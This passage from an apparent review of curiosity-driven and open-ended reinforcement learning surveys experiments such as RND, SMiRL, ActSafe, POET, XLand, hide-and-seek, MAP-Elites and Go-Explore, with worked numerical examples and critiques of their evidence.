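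A restart also loses value as the opening of the game becomes familiar to the agent. If a restart is worth only 1, the jump is worth 3.7, which is less than playing safe. With the other values unchanged, the agent in this example switches from jumping to playing safe when the value of a restart drops below about 1.4. Someone watching might conclude that the agent had learned to fear death, although it changed its behaviour only because the first level had become familiar.

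In their 54 environments, Burda and colleagues did not treat death as the end of an episode when calculating the curiosity reward. Death was "just another transition", which an agent would avoid only if it was boring. Their agents tended to avoid dying because it sent them back to the start of the game, where they could already predict what would happen.

The researchers made this choice mainly because an end-of-game signal can reveal the task. An agent that earns one point for every step it stays alive, and nothing after death, can get a high score in *Breakout*, because it has to keep hitting the ball to stay alive. Curiosity rewards based on squared errors are never negative, so if they stop at death, they also partly reward survival, even where there is little left to discover. A reward that was always negative would instead encourage the agent to end the game as soon as possible. In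 an experiment with episodic curiosity, it is therefore hard to separate what the agent does out of curiosity from what it does to stay alive.

### Exploring Montezuma's Revenge without points

Burda and colleagues compared episodic and non-episodic curiosity in RND agents trained on *Montezuma's Revenge* with no reward for points. The non-episodic agents found more rooms and scored higher. RND agents consistently found more than half of the first level's 24 rooms, and one non-episodic run, with a discount factor of 0.999, found 21.

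In the same setting, four of the five runs reached a best score of 6,700. The agents scored because they needed keys to open doors to new rooms. But they did not score consistently, because picking up a key stops being novel after enough repetitions, and an agent with no reward for points then has no reason to keep doing it. Adding the game score to the reward narrowed the gap in the number of rooms between the two treatments. Burda and colleagues think this was probably because the points helped the agents retain useful behaviour.

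Chance had a large effect on these results. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a lot depends on a few early choices, such as whether the agent leaves the first room to the left or the right. In experiments that included the game score, the researchers ran the same settings with five seeds and then with ten others, and got quite different averages. They attributed the difference mainly to these early choices, although they had also changed their code between the two sets of runs.

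After an RND agent had collected all the points it could reliably get, it often settled into playing near things that could kill it. It jumped back and forth over a rolling skull, moved in between laser gates, and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues call this "dancing with skulls" and saw similar behaviour in *Pitfall!*. These agents also received the game score, so curiosity was not their only reward. The researchers noticed the behaviour by watching the agents and did not count how often it happened.

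"Exploration by Random Network Distillation" suggests that the agent has little experience of dangerous situations because they are hard to get into and stay in. The predictor network has therefore trained on few similar screens, and its error remains high. This explanation fits the record of one episode, in which the novelty bonus rose sharply eight times when the agent narrowly escaped an enemy and four times when it lost a life. An agent like this may seem reckless because it gains from spending time close to danger, but it has to move skilfully enough to survive there, since dying returns it to the familiar opening.

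### When the world supplies the surprises

A curious agent gets less reward for returning to the start of a game that always starts the same way than for falling over, because a body can fall in many ways. *SMiRL* (Berseth, Geng and colleagues, 2019) tested curious agents in environments where unexpected things happen whatever the agent does. In three of them, a simulated humanoid slid towards a cliff, stood on a pedestal while objects flew at it, or stood on a treadmill that carried it backwards. With the ICM or RND as the only reward, the humanoid learned to jump off the cliff and the pedestal and to roll around on the treadmill, which increased the number and variety of its falls.

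In *Tetris*, the same kinds of agent built increasingly distinct patterns of blocks instead of clearing rows, and their scores fell during training. Their results also got worse in two scenarios from the shooting game *Doom*, in which enemies throw fireballs at the player.

Berseth and colleagues compared these agents with one that had the opposite reward. Their method, SMiRL, fits a simple model to the states the agent has seen so far in the current episode and rewards the agent with

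log p(new state)

where p is the probability that the model gives to the new state. A state with a probability of 0.5 earns −0.7, and one with a probability of 0.01 earns −4.6, so the agent does best by keeping things familiar. On the cliff, the humanoid learned to brace itself against the ground and stop at the edge. In *Tetris*, a full board is an unusual sight, so the agent learned to clear rows, and after enough training it played almost perfectly without ever losing. It also learned to dodge fireballs.

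The researchers attribute the difference to how *stable* each environment is. In a stable environment, little changes unless the agent acts purposefully, so an agent rewarded for novelty has to develop skills. In an unstable one, new states appear without any effort from the agent, and it needs skills to keep things the same. The researchers measured this by comparing state entropy, or the variety of states, under different rewards. In the maze game *Berzerk*, an RND agent's state entropy was 17.2 higher than a random agent's. In *Tetris*, the difference was only 1.5, which is within the margin of error, because random play already produces varied states.

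The results from the 54 environments are limited because curiosity had been tested mainly in stable environments, which suit it. Most of the Atari games that Berseth and colleagues examined are stable, though some, such as *Assault* and *Space Invaders*, are not. The comparison in *SMiRL* is selective in the other direction, since the researchers chose environments they knew to be unstable. In a stable environment, an agent rewarded for familiarity could earn the maximum reward by doing nothing.

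The two kinds of reward can also work together, because novelty is usually measured against a lifetime of experience and SMiRL measures familiarity within one episode. In a game where enemies chase the agent through a house, the doors to a safe room are in different places each time. With SMiRL alone, the agent did not explore enough to reach the safe room. When the researchers added a count bonus, it learned to search for the doors, accepting more surprise early in the episode in return for much less later. A novelty reward also helped the humanoid find a better way to walk on the treadmill.

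### Lava, ice and "safety first"

The experiments so far used different games, learning algorithms and treatments of death, so it is hard to tell how much of an agent's boldness comes from its intrinsic reward. *From Curiosity to Competence* (Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu, 2025) compared three intrinsic rewards in the same dangerous grid. Lava ended the episode, and ice made the agent slip in random directions. The agent started in a corner and had to pass through a gap between walls and lava to reach the rest of the grid. It could get to the largest area, further on, by a shortcut across the ice or by a longer but more reliable route.

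One agent was rewarded for novelty, or reaching states it had rarely visited, another for information gain, and a third for empowerment, measured one step ahead. Each agent had five runs of 10,000 steps. The information-gain agent explored the most, but it often died because it kept returning to the ice to learn to predict it and slipped into the lava. The empowerment agent stayed where it started and never died.

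True information gain would have fallen once the agent had learned the odds of slipping. But Mantiuk and colleagues found that their estimates of information gain often failed to distinguish what the agent could still learn from what was random. The deaths therefore do not show that an agent with a perfect measure of information gain would be equally reckless.

The empowered agent stayed still because it had little to gain from moving. It could turn left, turn right or move forward, so its empowerment was at most log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. It could already have that much in the starting cell, because on ordinary floor the three actions always led to different states, even in front of a wall. Its model also treated all outcomes of untried actions as equally likely, so unexplored places seemed to offer no control. Staying put avoided the lava, but it is not evidence that the agent could recognise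 or handle danger.

An agent rewarded for the sum of information gain and empowerment explored most of the grid and avoided the uncontrollable parts once it had identified them, so it made more discoveries per death than an agent given either reward alone. The combination had a smaller advantage when the experiment was repeated with *Dreamer*, an agent that learns a world model from images. With empowerment as its reward, the Dreamer agent explored the whole corner room where it started but still never got through the gap.

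Mantiuk and colleagues call the behaviour that empowerment produces "safety first", and suggest that the phrase might also describe people under threat of an electric shock. Their further tests show that this behaviour depends on the surroundings. In grids where nothing moved at random, the agent rewarded for empowerment settled in open areas away from walls and lava. In grids where walls or balls moved at random, it kept roaming, because it could retain its influence only by responding to the changes. The agent rewarded for information gain got stuck near its starting point in such grids, where it kept following the random movements.

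### Keeping curiosity within limits

A robot that explores the real world can break itself or injure someone, and a curiosity reward does not reliably discourage this. One approach keeps the curiosity reward but restricts the policies the robot may try. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) separates learning into two stages. In the first, the agent's only reward is its world model's uncertainty about what will happen, and in the second, it pursues the extrinsic reward. In both stages, the designer specifies a cost, such as 1 for each collision, and a limit on the total cost per episode.

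The agent considers every model of the world that still fits its data and judges a policy by the worst outcome any of them predicts. Suppose the limit is five collisions, and the three remaining models predict one, three and eight collisions for a new policy. The agent cannot use that policy yet, but it can use a more careful one to look for situations where the models disagree. If the results rule out the model that predicts eight, the worst case falls to three collisions and the new policy becomes available. (The full method also considers how much a new policy differs from one the agent already considers safe.) Curiosity therefore helps to loosen the restrictions on the agent, because reducing uncertainty can show that more policies are safe.

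This requires at least one safe starting policy, which could come from a simulator or recorded demonstrations. As and colleagues prove that the agent then stays within the limit throughout learning with high probability, provided the environment meets certain conditions, such as changing smoothly in response to the agent's actions. They also built a practical version for tasks with camera images. It broke the limits much less often than other methods, but this is a weaker result than the one they proved for the idealised version.

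A simpler option is a *safety filter*, which checks each action the agent chooses and replaces it if it looks dangerous. Engineers can add a filter to almost any agent, but As and colleagues point out that it can make exploration arbitrarily bad. For example, if the most informative route passes close to a hazard, a filter may keep turning the agent back without giving it a reason to look for another route.

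*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) made the worst-case check more practical by enforcing the limits on a small sample of plausible models at once. The method worked in simulation and on real robots. It needs no curiosity bonus because it guides exploration by constraining the model's uncertainty instead of rewarding the agent for it.

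## What changes when goals and worlds keep growing?

A curious agent in a fixed world eventually has little left to discover, like a robot that has entered every cell of its maze. A better reward formula can slow this down, but it can't create new things to discover. Some researchers have tried to get around this limit by letting agents set their own goals, so that they can find new things to do in a familiar room. Others have let the environment grow as the agents improve.

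### Agents that set their own goals

An *autotelic* agent invents its own goals and decides which to practise. It repeats a loop:

1. Propose a goal, such as pushing a joystick to the left.
2. Try to reach it.
3. Measure how close the result came.
4. Choose the next goal, favouring those where success is improving fastest.

The third step gives each goal its own reward function. The fourth chooses which goal to practise by learning progress, measured here by improvement in the agent's success rate instead of its predictions. Suppose a robot's recent success rate has risen from 90% to 92% at moving its hand and from 20% to 45% at pushing a joystick, but has stayed at 0% for moving a ball. The robot practises with the joystick because its success rate has risen most there.

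The humanoid robot that progressed from its hand to joysticks, a toy crane and a ball used this loop. Oudeyer explains that the robot could learn even from its failures. If it tried to move its hand to the right, but the hand went left and knocked a joystick, it learned about the joystick.

An agent can set many more goals using language than using a list of object movements, but it can't practise each one often enough to measure its progress. *MAGELLAN* (2025) addresses this with a language-model agent that learns to predict its own learning progress and applies what it learns to similar goals. Practice at finding a red key could help it estimate how quickly it would learn to find a blue one.

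A language model can also propose the goals. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) describes a system by Nachkov and colleagues that prompts a language model to invent its own tasks and keep notes in files. Because the designers made task generation a fixed stage, the system's goals are not evidence that the model tends to set goals unprompted. The goals a language model chooses may also differ from a person's, as the title of *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) indicates.

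Evidence that language models are good judges of progress is weak. In *LLM-Driven Intrinsic Motivation for Sparse Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Quadros, Silva and Alves (2025) used a language model to rate, from 0 to 10, how much each new state would help an agent find a key, open a door and reach a goal. They added this rating to a novelty reward and concluded that the combination worked better than novelty alone. However, they ran each method only three times. With novelty alone, one agent learned well, one moderately and one not at all. With the ratings added, two learned moderately and one barely learned. The researchers also set the task themselves, so the experiment tests only whether a language model can judge progress, not whether it can choose goals.

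### POET: obstacle courses that breed

An agent with its own goals still can't do anything that its world doesn't allow. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, made the world change too. Their algorithm keeps a population of obstacle courses, each paired with a neural network that controls a simulated two-legged walker. It starts with flat ground and an untrained walker, then repeats three operations:

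- It makes random changes to courses whose walkers already do well, for example by raising a stump or widening a gap. It discards new courses that are too easy or too hard, and gives priority to those least like earlier ones.
- It trains each walker on its own course.
- It tries walkers on one another's courses, and replaces a walker if another does better.

The walkers have no curiosity reward. They earn points for moving forward, with small deductions for tilting and effort, and lose 100 for falling. A course counts as solved when a walker reaches the end with at least 230 points. The preference for novelty applies to the courses, so it affects the walkers only through what they have to cross.

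Copying walkers between courses produced some of POET's most useful discoveries. In one run, a walker learned to shuffle across flat ground on its knees. POET copied it to a new course with small stumps, where it eventually learned to stand up and jump. POET then copied the upright walker back to the flat course, where further training raised its score to 349. With the same amount of training, the kneeling walker reached only 309 and never learned to stand.

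Each of POET's three main runs took about ten days on 256 processor cores. When Wang and colleagues trained new walkers directly on difficult courses that POET had solved, the walkers typically stopped in front of the first serious obstacle to avoid the penalty for falling. Training walkers on a flat course that gradually became more like the difficult one also failed in the hardest cases. POET itself solved none of the courses in its most difficult category when walkers couldn't transfer between courses. The walkers' skills therefore depended on both the variety of courses and the transfers between them.

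### XLand and AdA: one agent, billions of tasks

POET trains a separate specialist for each course. Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues instead trained single agents to handle a huge range of tasks in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021). Their environment, DeepMind's *XLand*, generates three-dimensional worlds with ramps, movable objects and other players. It also generates goals, such as "hold a purple sphere while near a yellow one". The agent is told its goal and earns 1 point for every step on which it meets that goal, but it can't observe the points while playing.

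The training tasks change with the agent's ability. Before using a task, the system has both the agent and a randomly acting player try it ten times. It keeps the task if the random player does badly and the agent usually does better but rarely scores highly. As the agent masters the easier tasks, the system replaces them with harder ones.

The researchers also changed the reward for the first two rounds of training. An agent that has met its goal without knowing it could lose points by touching anything, which discourages it from experimenting. They therefore rewarded the agent for reaching its goal, then for undoing it, then for reaching it again, which made it explore much more. After five rounds and about 700,000 different games, the final agent scored at least some points on every test task that a person could complete.

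Some of the agent's behaviour looked like general habits. In one task, it had to put a black cube and a yellow cube near a purple one but not near each other. For about 50 seconds it repeatedly rearranged the cubes and looked at them, then stopped when it found a layout that worked. In another, it had to reach a higher floor without a ramp, a situation that never came up in training. It threw objects around until a slab landed against the ledge, froze the slab in place with a gadget and climbed up. Stooke and colleagues say it may have been looking for a hidden ramp, or may simply tend to move things around when it doesn't know what to do.

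These are single episodes chosen for their interest. There is stronger evidence that later versions of the agent avoided conflict more often when playing against copies of themselves. The researchers saved 13 versions during training and had every pair play a game in 1,000 different worlds. Each player needed one of two spheres, and they could avoid a conflict by choosing different ones. Avoiding conflict more often did not, on average, earn the later versions more points.

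DeepMind built its next agent, *AdA*, to learn by trial and error within a few minutes. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes how DeepMind added hidden rules to XLand. For example, two objects might vanish when they touch and a new one appear. AdA gets several attempts at each task. The world resets between attempts but AdA's memory doesn't, so a rule it discovers in the first attempt can earn points in all later ones. This gives it a reason to experiment without any curiosity reward.

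AdA trained for 100 billion steps on tasks from a pool of 25 billion. On unfamiliar tasks, it typically began by trying different combinations of objects, then repeated whatever worked and became faster at it. Its scores improved with further attempts on more than 80% of the test tasks, even though its network no longer changed. People could solve one task that AdA could not, which required using one object as a tool to move another. Such situations are extremely rare in XLand, so even AdA's broad habits depended on what had been useful in its training tasks.

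### Hide-and-seek and curiosity in the same world

A world can also grow more demanding because other agents in it are learning. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI (2019) trained teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated arena with walls, boxes and ramps. The hiders had time to prepare before the seekers could move. The hiders earned 1 point per step if the seekers could see none of them and lost 1 point otherwise, while the seekers earned the opposite. Neither team earned points for touching objects.

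The teams went through six stages:

1. Seekers chased, and hiders ran away.
2. After about 25 million episodes, hiders built shelters from boxes and locked them in place.
3. After another 75 million, seekers used ramps to get over the walls.
4. Some 10 million episodes later, hiders dragged the ramps to the edge of the arena and locked them before building a shelter.
5. By 380 million episodes, seekers had learned to climb a locked ramp onto a box and "surf" the box to the shelter. This exploited an oversight in the simulation, which let agents push themselves along without touching the ground.
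6. Hiders locked all the boxes before building.

The researchers then placed agents with a curiosity reward in a similar arena. The agents' behaviour depended on what the reward counted. When it counted only box positions, a single agent regularly moved the boxes and learned to find its way around. When it also counted the boxes' rotation and speed, or everything the agents could observe, they moved the boxes much less. With the full observations, random network distillation (RND) did slightly better than counting. A designer could get a curious agent to handle boxes, but only by limiting the count to box positions.

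The comparison is limited because it measured how far agents and boxes moved, which can't distinguish building a shelter from pushing boxes around. The curious agents and their boxes also started within a quarter of the arena, to leave new places to explore, whereas in hide-and-seek agents and boxes could start anywhere. When Baker and colleagues trained both kinds of agent further on five new tasks, those from hide-and-seek did slightly better on three. On a test of counting hidden boxes, the agents with a count-based reward did slightly better.

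### Separating the reward from the world

Hide-and-seek replaces curiosity with a competitive reward and also adds opponents whose new strategies keep creating new problems, so comparing its agents with curious ones can't show how much each change contributed. Another experiment in the study is more informative because it kept the hide-and-seek reward and simplified the arena.

| Players per team | Boxes | Walls | Starting positions | Stages reached |
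|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 3–9, random shapes | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1–3 | 3–9, random shapes | None | Random | 4 |
| 1 | 3–9, random shapes | None | Random | 2 |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | None | Fixed | 2 |

With the same reward, the number of stages fell from six to two as the arena became less varied. In some of the simpler versions, hiders never built shelters and instead carried boxes around as shields. Even in a varied arena, training runs that used much smaller batches of experience never learned to defend against ramps.

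The AdA experiments also varied the world while keeping the training method fixed. Agents trained on the pool of 25 billion tasks did better on new tasks than agents of the same size trained on 200 million, and the gap was larger for bigger networks. In XLand, agents trained without the early reward for reaching and undoing goals scored on far fewer tasks, even though the same kinds of task were available. With neither that reward nor the adaptive choice of tasks, they learned nothing useful.

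These results show that a richer world can produce more complex behaviour without a change of reward. They are weaker evidence about curiosity, because POET's walkers, AdA and the hide-and-seek teams all learned from task rewards. A proper test would compare curiosity and task rewards in both a fixed world and a growing one, and none of these studies did that.

### Worlds written by language models

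POET could change only the obstacle settings its designers had listed. Many of its successors use language models to write new environments as code. *Embodied Co-Design for Rapidly Evolving Agents* (2025) describes LLM-POET, in which a language model proposes increasingly difficult terrain for a population of soft robots. *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (2026) surveys similar systems. OMNI-EPIC keeps only the new environments it rates as interesting, and SimWorld Studio checks the physics and appearance of the three-dimensional scenes it builds. Agent-World applies the idea to agents that use software tools, varying the tools and databases to expose gaps in the agents' abilities.

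In *COvolve* (2026), language models write both the environments and the policies, as opponents in a game. The prompt specifies that a new grid world should lower the score of a weighted mixture of the existing policies. The mixture matters because a world designed to defeat only the latest policy might be easy for an older one. The program must also check that the goal can be reached, since an impossible maze would lower every score but give the policies nothing to learn. The prompt also fixes the size of the grid and allows at most six doors, so the designers still limit how far these worlds can grow.

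*Is this machine playing?* argues that an engineered signal, such as novelty or learning progress, still defines what counts as development in POET, XLand and agents that set their own goals. The agent or algorithm may choose the next challenge, but a person has decided how it chooses.

### What counts as open-ended?

Television static never repeats itself, but few people would call it open-ended. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024) therefore defines open-endedness by how well an observer can predict a system's output. *ROTATE* (2025), a method for training agents to work with unfamiliar partners, writes out the definition's two conditions. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's average error in predicting the item produced at time T after seeing everything up to time t.

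- **Novelty:** for any t and any later T, there is a still later T′ with ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T).
- **Learnability:** for any t < t′ < T, ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T).

Suppose an observer has seen POET's first 10 courses and predicts the 20th with an error of 0.3 and the 50th with an error of 0.6. The courses are novel because later ones are harder to predict from the first 10. They are also learnable if the error for the 50th course falls to 0.2 once the observer has seen 40 courses. Static isn't learnable because watching more of it doesn't improve the predictions.

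Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, object that an agent could keep producing novel and learnable behaviour without getting better at anything. They propose to measure how much an agent must know to do as well as it does. The *bit-equivalent* of a reward level ρ is

B(ρ) = the least information about the environment needed to choose an action with an expected reward of at least ρ

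An environment is open-ended if some agent can make the average bit-equivalent grow in proportion to time. The theory covers *bandits*, problems in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown rewards, like a gambler facing a row of slot machines. Specifying the best of eight machines takes at most 3 bits, however long the gambler plays. Even an infinite row isn't open-ended if the machines' average payouts are independent draws from the same distribution, because the average bit-equivalent can then grow only as fast as the logarithm of the number of plays. That logarithm is about 20 bits after a million plays.

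One example of an open-ended environment has an endless row of switches. Each switch adds a hidden amount to the reward while it is on, and about 16% of these amounts are positive. An agent can keep finding good switches and leaving them on, so what it learns stays useful. The rewards don't have to grow without limit, because a version with rewards of only 0 or 1 is also open-ended. But standard learning methods fail to keep learning even in an open-ended environment like this. With one method, the agent tries to turn on infinitely many switches at once, and restricting it to a fixed number of switches limits what it can learn.

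### Does behaviour keep getting more complex?

So far, the longest experiments either level off or seem likely to. Baker and colleagues expect no more than six stages in their version of hide-and-seek. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) measured progress in POET by counting the new courses that were neither too easy nor too hard for any walker so far in the run, and that a walker later solved. In the original POET, this count stopped rising after about 20,000 rounds because the algorithm was running out of new combinations of stumps, gaps and rough ground.

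The enhanced version generates its landscapes with small neural networks that can grow more complicated, so it can produce almost any shape of ground. It also tests novelty in a new way, by ranking all the walkers on each course and counting the course as novel if their order is unusual. For example, a walker that keeps one leg raised wastes energy and comes last on flat ground, but may come first among high stumps.

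The count was still rising after 60,000 rounds, though more slowly after about 30,000 because harder courses took longer to solve. The richer landscapes probably explain most of the improvement. When the researchers used the new novelty test with the old obstacles, the courses were no more varied or difficult than before. The researchers expect even the enhanced version to level off eventually, once it can't generate any new terrain that the walker can physically cross.

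Walkers in the enhanced version tended to specialise in particular kinds of course, so much of the growing range of behaviours was spread across the population. A rising count therefore doesn't mean that any one walker is becoming more versatile.

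## Do behaviours found by exploring last, and do they help with later tasks?

A population of agents can keep a new behaviour by preserving it in one member. But most curious agents have a single policy, so learning something new changes the neural network that produced their earlier behaviour. A robot arm rewarded only for curiosity may learn to lift a cube, stop once lifting becomes predictable, and then fail to lift it when a later task requires it.

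### Why new behaviour replaces old

Groth, Wulfmeier and colleagues (2021), in *Is Curiosity All You Need?*, studied this problem in simulated robots. Their reward depends on how badly a world model predicts the next state:

reward = tanh(10 × squared prediction error)

The tanh function keeps the reward between 0 and 1. Suppose that when the arm first lifts a cube, the squared error is 0.1, which earns a reward of 0.76. Balancing the cube on its edge has an error of 0.05 and earns 0.46, so the arm does better by lifting. After thousands of lifts, the error for lifting has fallen to 0.005 and its reward to 0.05. Balancing still earns 0.46, about nine times as much.

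The learning algorithm then adjusts the policy's weights to favour balancing. Because the reward doesn't depend on lifting, these adjustments can alter the weights that made lifting possible, and lifting may get worse or disappear. This is *catastrophic forgetting*, which can affect any neural network whose training data keep changing.

The change is gradual because the policy learns from a store of recent experience, in which each action keeps the reward that the world model gave it at the time. The policy therefore learns to do well on a mixture of recent versions of the reward. As new experience replaces the oldest, the versions that favoured lifting eventually drop out of the mixture.

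A robot arm that has stopped lifting objects may still be able to lift them. Its policy may now favour something else, and a little practice with a reward for lifting might bring the behaviour back. Watching the arm explore cannot show whether it has kept the ability, because lifting is no longer rewarded during exploration.

### Two robots over 100,000 episodes

Groth and colleagues trained a robot arm and a humanoid for 100,000 episodes each, with curiosity as the only reward. The arm had a three-fingered gripper and worked in a bin with sloping walls, which held a red cube and a blue one of the same size. Each episode lasted 20 seconds. The arm's behaviour changed as follows:

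| Episode (approximate) | What the arm did |
|---|---|
| Start | Pushed both cubes around, then up the sloping walls, which made them easier to pick up |
| 15,000 | Began to favour the red cube, and lifted it for a sustained period |
| 25,000 | Picked up a cube reliably without using the walls |
| 40,000 | Took cubes out of the workspace and carried them long distances, but lower |
| 70,000 | Balanced cubes on their edges and corners |
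| 80,000 | Began moving both cubes at once |

The researchers suggest that lifting reinforced the arm's interactions with the red cube because it added something new to predict, the cube's height. They saved a snapshot of the policy every 100 episodes and ran each one 20 times. The snapshots showed sustained lifting between about episodes 20,000 and 35,000. These tests measured only reaching and lifting, so the evidence for the other behaviours comes from watching the robot.

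The humanoid spent its first 2,000 episodes learning to balance, then stumbled forwards and backwards. After about 30,000 episodes it swung its arms to take bigger steps, and by 40,000 it could stand on one foot with the other leg stretched out. It also learned to catch itself when falling backwards, which led it to sit down and move around on the ground. Around 55,000 episodes it went back to walking, now with quick turns and safe backward leaps. From about 70,000 it returned to balancing, with added knee bends and stretches.

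The humanoid's episodes ended early if its hip tilted more than 15 degrees from upright. As with episodic curiosity in games, this partly rewarded the robot for staying up, so curiosity alone does not explain its early progress in balancing. The humanoid's return to walking and balancing also shows that a behaviour can reappear after a long absence. The study does not establish whether the humanoid relearned these movements or had kept some of the ability.

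Each timeline comes from a single seed. Groth and colleagues report that varied behaviour appeared consistently, but one run per robot is not enough to tell whether the order or timing is typical. The cubes were the same size, so an arm with another seed might have favoured the blue one.

### Putting saved policies to use

The researchers then tested whether the snapshots could help an untrained policy learn to lift the red cube. They gave the policy five snapshots chosen at random from one period of the curious run. The snapshots stayed fixed, and a hierarchical learning method combined them with the new policy. For comparison, another agent received hand-designed extra rewards for reaching and moving the red cube.

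Snapshots from episodes 10,000 to 20,000 and 20,000 to 30,000 sped up learning about as much as the hand-designed rewards, while those from the first 10,000 episodes helped less. In their summary, Groth and colleagues say that the middle period gave the fastest progress, although lifting was most sustained later. A snapshot may therefore help because it brings the arm into contact with the cube, even if it does not yet lift well.

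The results for the lifting task are averages over five seeds. However, the test used nothing from the last 70,000 episodes, when the arm was mostly doing other things, and it did not include an agent that learned to lift without help. The arm had also already discovered lifting during the curious run, so snapshots might help less with a task unlike anything in that run.

Saving snapshots is easy, but 100,000 episodes produce 1,000 of them, and someone has to decide which to keep. Skill discovery avoids some of this work by storing several behaviours in one network and selecting them with a code, and some language-model agents keep skills in a written memory. Groth and colleagues consider it an open question how an agent should recognise which behaviours to keep, especially if it never stops discovering new ones.

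### An archive of different behaviours

Another way to prevent overwriting is to let a new behaviour replace an old one only if the two are of the same kind. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) introduced MAP-Elites, an algorithm that does this with a grid. The designer chooses a measure of performance and a few features that distinguish behaviours. Each cell represents one combination of feature values and holds the best behaviour found so far with that combination.

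Suppose the designer wants a legged robot to have many gaits. Performance is speed, and the features are body height (crouched or upright) and step length (short, medium or long), which gives six cells. The search might begin like this:

1. The algorithm tries three random controllers. One crouches and takes short steps at 0.2 metres per second. The other two walk upright with medium steps, at 0.5 and 0.3, so the algorithm keeps only the faster of them.
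2. It picks the crouching controller at random, makes a small random change to a copy and runs the copy. This one takes long steps at 0.1 metres per second. It is the slowest so far, but its cell is empty, so the algorithm keeps it.
3. It changes a copy of that slow controller. The result walks upright with medium steps at 0.7 metres per second and replaces the one that managed 0.5.
4. It changes a copy of the new upright controller. The result crouches and takes short steps at 0.15 metres per second. The cell already holds a faster gait, so the algorithm discards the new one.

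The grid now looks like this, with speeds in metres per second:

| | Short steps | Medium steps | Long steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crouched | 0.2 | empty | 0.1 |
| Upright | empty | 0.7 | empty |

A slow gait with long steps led to the fastest gait, but an algorithm that kept only the fastest gait found so far would have discarded the slow one. Mouret and Clune cite an experiment in which MAP-Elites found better solutions for each cell than separate searches did.

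A cell can stay empty because the robot's body makes that behaviour impossible, or because the search has not found a way to do it. The grid therefore records the behaviours found so far and may leave out others the robot could perform.

MAP-Elites is a *quality-diversity* algorithm, which searches for solutions that are both good and different from one another. *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting with Physics-Indexed Specialist Memory* (2026) describes how a damaged robot used an archive of such solutions, which researchers had filled in simulation beforehand. The robot tried some of the stored behaviours, using a statistical model to choose which to try next, and found a working gait within minutes. A newer method, TeLAPA, stores varied policies for each task an agent has learned. When a new or familiar task begins, short trials show which stored policy is the best starting point. In TeLAPA's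 tests, the designers told the agent when the task had changed, but an agent exploring by itself would have to notice the change.

The archive can also help a robot learn when its body changes. In *Time to Play* (2025), the strength of a simulated robot's motors relative to its weight changes over time, as it does in a growing animal. The algorithm adapts behaviours from the archive to the changed body instead of starting again.

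To get these benefits, MAP-Elites has to run a very large number of candidate solutions, as Vassiliades and Mouret (2018) note in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*. The behaviours it keeps also depend on which features the designer chooses. If the designer of the walking robot records only height and step length, the algorithm treats a gait that drags one leg as the same kind of behaviour as one that does not, and keeps whichever is faster. According to *Autonomously Acquiring Robot Manipulation Skills with Language-Driven Quality-Diversity* (2026), the main difficulty in using one variant of MAP-Elites is choosing the features, performance measure and condition for success, because this normally requires an expert.

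### An archive of places

A curious agent can also forget how to get somewhere. In *Go-Explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019) describe an agent that starts between two mazes, explores half of the west maze, then happens to enter the east maze and explores all of it. By then its policy has probably lost the route to the unexplored half of the west maze. The curiosity reward does not lead the agent back either, because the start of that route is no longer novel. They call this *detachment*.

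An agent that still remembers a route may fail to follow it, because most algorithms add random actions to encourage exploration. Ecoffet and colleagues call this *derailment*. If a route requires 100 exact actions and 1% of actions go wrong, the agent completes it 37% of the time. If 5% go wrong, it succeeds less than 1% of the time.

Their algorithm, *Go-Explore*, addresses both problems by storing places and the routes to them. It starts with an archive that contains only the starting state, and then repeats these steps:

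1. Choose a stored state, with a preference for promising ones, such as those the agent has rarely visited.
2. Return to it without any random exploration.
3. Explore from there, for example by taking random actions.
4. Add any new states to the archive. If the agent has found a shorter or higher-scoring route to a known state, replace the old route.

The 2019 version groups similar game screens by shrinking each one to a grey image of 11 by 8 pixels and treating screens with the same small image as one place.

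Go-Explore's archive stores places an agent can reach, while MAP-Elites typically stores different ways of behaving. Go-Explore also extends existing routes instead of changing a policy and rerunning it from the start.

In *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020), Go-Explore raised the average score in *Montezuma's Revenge* to 43,791, almost four times the previous best. The researchers also compared it with an agent given a count-based curiosity reward. In this task, a simulated robot arm had to put an object on one of four shelves, two of them behind latched doors. Both methods divided the possible states into the same cells. Go-Explore quickly found ways to reach every shelf. The curiosity-driven agent never earned the task reward, even after a billion frames, 50 times as many as Go-Explore used for exploration. It received curiosity reward for touching the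 object but never learned to grasp it reliably. Evidence from the experiment suggested that derailment was the cause.

The successful routes varied widely. In some, the arm threw the object onto the shelf, and in others it put the object down gently. But a stored route is only a sequence of actions that worked once, and a small disturbance can make it fail. The researchers therefore used the routes as demonstrations to train a policy, which put the object on the chosen shelf in 99% of trials.

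The main versions of Go-Explore return to a place by restoring a saved state of the simulator, which is impossible with a real robot. Ecoffet and colleagues also built a version that learns a policy for returning. *TopoExplore* (2026) improves the choice of where to return by looking for unvisited areas surrounded by places already in the archive. Across 189 test environments, it typically reached the goal in 126,000 steps, compared with 186,000 for Go-Explore. It did not improve the score in *Montezuma's Revenge*.

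### Exploring first and learning a task later

An archive preserves behaviours or routes, but it may not be the best preparation for a task that nobody has specified yet. *URLB* (Laskin, Yarats and colleagues, 2021) introduced the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark to compare how well different intrinsic rewards prepare an agent for later tasks. It includes 12 tasks for three simulated robots: a two-legged walker, a four-legged walker and an arm. An agent first spends up to 2 million steps with only an intrinsic reward, then has 100,000 steps to learn a task such as running or reaching for a particular place.

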